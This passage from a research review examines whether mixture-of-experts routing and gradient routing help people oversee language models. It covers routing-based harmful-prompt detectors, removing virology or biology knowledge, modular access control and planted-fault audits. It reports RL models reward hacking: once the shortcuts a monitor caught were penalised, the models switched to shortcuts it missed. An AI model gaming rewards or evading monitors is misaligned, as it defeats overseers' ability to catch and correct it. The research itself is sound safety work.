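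The error rate counts unsafe requests that the system lets through and safe requests that it refuses. It fell from 33.6% to 4.4% for Qwen3-VL and from 67.8% to 5.4% for Kimi-VL. But refusals of safe requests rose from 3% to 5.5% for Qwen3-VL and to 12% for Kimi-VL. Kimi-VL's score on a general exam also fell from 43% to 37%, probably because the detector blocked some harmless questions.

The detector works without making the experts interpretable. Versions that used only early, middle or late layers all caught most unsafe requests, and the scores that influenced the detector's output had almost no correlation with the experts that a separate method had linked to safety. Boosting those experts hardly made the models safer. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) supports this with a much smaller comparison of ten harmless and ten harmful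 prompts. Covering 80% of the routing took 176 of Mixtral's 256 experts for the harmless group and 174 for the harmful one. Most experts served both groups, so the detectors must be adding up many small differences.

It is also doubtful that this kind of detector needs a modular model. Router scores are just the token's vector h multiplied by the router's matrix P, so a linear detector with weights w computes

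w · (Ph) = (Pᵀw) · h

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the token's vector. A probe on the vectors could therefore find anything the detector finds in the router scores, and dense models have such vectors too. The router scores are just a shorter list of numbers that the model has already computed.

Mixtures offer an extra way to detect harmful prompts when the overseer isn't allowed to see the text. In *RouteScan*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted how many processor threads each expert used while a model read a prompt. This count rises with the number of tokens the expert receives, so a company could give it to a regulator without revealing the prompt or the model's internal vectors. In four mixtures, a detector using these counts gave a harmful prompt a higher score than a harmless one in more than 91% of random pairs, even for kinds of harm absent from its training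 data.

Lv and colleagues could not reliably reconstruct prompts from these totals, although some general information about the prompts remained. Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most of a text from routing, but they had a record of the experts selected for each token, and totals for a whole prompt discard that detail.

Both detectors classify the user's request, and routing on a prompt poorly predicts routing on the answer. Neither study tested whether routing reveals a model's misbehavior when the request is harmless.

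### Choosing where a model learns something

Wang, Bhagia and Min also suggest switching off EMO's experts for gambling, spam or adult content in products for children, and giving only some users access to its biomedical experts. They did not test this either. Results from other models are a reason for caution. Only one of six groups in Command A+ clearly passed the removal test, and removing a subject's experts from Monet left most of its knowledge of that subject in place. In both models, the location of the knowledge emerged during training, and researchers had to look for it afterwards.

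Gradient routing reverses the order, because developers choose the location before training. At each step, training calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change every parameter to reduce the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these changes depending on the text. To remove a subject from a language model, they follow three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add extra neurons to some layers.
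2. **Route.** Train on all the text, but when the text concerns the unwanted subject, let the extra neurons learn and block or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

Suppose a model should output 1 on stories about forests. Its original neurons contribute 0.2 and the extra ones contribute 0, so the output is 0.8 too low. On a story labeled "forest", only the extra neurons change, and they learn to add 0.8. Deleting them later returns the output to 0.2.

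This design also offers some protection against missing labels. If nobody labelled a forest story, all the neurons can learn from it. But the extra neurons already add 0.8, so almost no error remains and the original neurons learn little. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. If the developers had instead filtered out the labelled stories, the extra neurons would not exist, and training on the story they missed would push the original neurons from 0.2 towards 1. Absorption relies on the cooperation between parts that Jacobs and colleagues wanted to prevent in 1991.

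Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing on a small model trained on children's stories, treating any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands as unwanted. When all the unwanted stories were labelled, filtering them out of the training data made them hardest for the model to relearn. When only some were labelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories, especially as they routed more text.

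They then trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed only 20 tokens connected with virology, such as "RNA" and "influenza". Deleting the reserved neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so at first it harmed predictions more on the text they wanted to keep. After a short repair, and retraining on two virology examples, the remaining increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on ordinary text. The method had only partly separated virology from other knowledge.

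### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method. Their version, selective gradient masking, reserves some parameters in every layer and sorts the training text into three groups:

- On text that a classifier labels as the unwanted subject, only the reserved parameters learn.
- On text that is clearly about something else, the reserved parameters are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
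- On everything else, the whole model learns as usual.

Researchers used gradient masking to train a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Among models that were equally good at other subjects, the one trained with gradient masking was worst at biology, as intended. It needed about 5–6% more computation to reach a given level of general performance.

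The researchers then trained each model on biology again until it predicted biology text as well as an unrestricted model. They also tried this on a model whose biology knowledge had been the target of a standard unlearning method, which adjusts a finished model:

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn, in tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
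| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so 92 million is about two-thirds of the amount used to teach the subject from scratch. This resistance to relearning may come partly from the model being slightly weaker in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned biology in much the same way.

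In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it. This leakage was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters. Spanish is also easy to separate from English because many of its words never occur in English text.

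### Several removable modules in one model

A company might want to offer virology knowledge to a vaccine laboratory but not to the public. If it filtered the training data, it would have to train a separate model for each kind of customer. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model with four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The label on the training text determines which module runs and learns, so there is no learned router. The company later decides which modules each customer gets.

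Each model's score is the fraction of training after which an ordinary model reached the same prediction error. A score of 0.6 on virology, for example, means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. This score is far from total ignorance, partly because much of any text's predictability comes from general English.

With complete labels, the modular model nearly matched separately filtered models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and it took one training run instead of five. It also resisted retraining on about half a million tokens of a removed subject roughly as well as the filtered models. But small adapters trained on each subject, attached to a model that had not been trained on any of them, did about as well as the modules.

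The modules had a clear advantage when half of the training text had no labels. They scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, where lower is better, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. Filtering remains the better choice when a developer can identify nearly all the dangerous text and needs only one version of the model, but gradient routing is more attractive when labels are unreliable or different users need different abilities.

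All these scores measure how well a model predicts text, which is only indirect evidence of what someone could do with the model. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would remain after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Unwanted behaviour instead of unwanted knowledge

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which can include shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. A monitor can catch some of these shortcuts, but when the researchers penalised the ones it caught, the models learned to use others that it missed.

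They therefore left the scores alone and used the monitor only to decide where learning took place. Flagged attempts changed only one set of extra neurons, which the researchers later deleted. Other attempts changed both that set and a second set, which the researchers kept. After the deletion, the largest model tested almost never took shortcuts of any kind, and it was better at the task than before training.

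This doesn't always work. Some useful skills can end up in the deleted neurons, and what those neurons learn from detected shortcuts may not cover undetected ones. Ward and colleagues also doubt that absorption is the main explanation. In the largest model, the undetectable shortcuts never became common during training, apparently because an easier, detectable one already earned the reward. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish, but Ward and colleagues saw no such clear separation in their own small experiments.

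### Do auditors find more faults in a modular model?

The work on EMO, Monet, MoE-X and gradient routing doesn't show whether modular structure helps people oversee a model. None of it compares how many faults people or automated auditors find in modular and dense models using tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders.

Developers use modular structure to catch problems during training. According to *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, its developers track how many tokens each expert receives and how similar the experts' outputs are. The second measure reveals experts that share the load evenly but have all learned nearly the same thing. When a router collapses onto a few experts, the developers replace it with a stable router from nearby. But only a mixture of experts can have these faults, so detecting them doesn't make a mixture easier to audit than a dense model.

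A proper experiment would need faults that the researchers already know about. *LACUNA* (2026) does something similar to test tools that delete information from trained models. It trains six groups of personal profiles into six separate sets of parameters, so researchers can check whether a tool meant to delete three of the groups changes the right parameters. But an audit experiment should introduce its faults through the training text and let training determine where they are stored, because putting each fault in a single module would give the modular model an unfair advantage.

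Researchers could train a dense model and a modular one to similar ability on the same text, including the same faults. One fault might be a wrong drug dose for patients over 70, and another a habit of recommending one company's products. Some should appear only when two subjects meet, such as medicine and law. Auditors who don't know the faults would then get equal time and the same standard tools, with three conditions:

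- the dense model;
- the modular model, with routing logs and descriptions of its experts;
- the modular model, with the descriptions shuffled among the experts.

If auditors in the third condition did as well as those in the second, the descriptions would be useless. If they reported more false faults with equal confidence, the descriptions would be creating false confidence. The experiment would need about 90 audits per condition to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the share of audits that found the fault rose from 50% to 70%. That is a lot of work for people, but automated auditors could do it.

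### Abilities that no single part contains

Even a perfect map of the modules might not show what they can do together. For example, someone without the virology module still has a model with general knowledge of biology and chemistry, and could add missing facts to the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous ability from useful ones when they overlap heavily.

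Cloud and colleagues reply that gradient routing could at least make the trade-off less severe. A safe filter might have to exclude so much biology that the model becomes useless for the subject, whereas gradient routing could in principle isolate a narrower set of abilities. They present this as a possibility, and the virology results are too rough to confirm it.

Oversight is also harder when modules can be combined. Roland and colleagues found that turning on all four modules left performance on virology unchanged, although the modules had never run together during training. But they tested how well the model predicted text in each subject, which wouldn't reveal a new ability that came from using two modules at once. Four modules allow 16 combinations and 20 allow more than a million, so developers would have to test the particular combinations they release.

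### Names that promise too much

Naming experts after topics such as "health" may mislead overseers about what a model is doing when those experts are active. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) describes a model with experts named after risk categories. If all the experts ran equally often, each would run 5.6% of the time, but those for national security, sexual content and public disorder ran more than 8% of the time on average, and often ran on requests from other categories. Seeing one of them run would therefore be weak evidence that a request belonged to its category.

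Better descriptions can mislead in subtler ways. In RouterInterp, Lasy and colleagues assign each feature to at most one expert, to highlight how the experts differ. If a feature for financial fraud helps to select two experts, only one expert's description can mention it. An auditor who searched the descriptions for fraud would find that expert and have no reason to examine the other.

The same caution applies to safety training. According to *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), this training can make a mixture-of-experts model appear safer by changing how much it relies on particular experts without correcting the unsafe ones, which leaves its safe behaviour fragile.

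A module's name is more trustworthy when developers assign the module's training data in advance, but it still doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is only in that module. In the main experiment by Roland and colleagues, text about virology always trained the virology module, and half of the time also trained the shared part of the model. They allowed this because it improves the model's grasp of virology when the module is on. A company can therefore learn from the module's name which text trained it, but still has to test the model without the module to find out how much virology remains.
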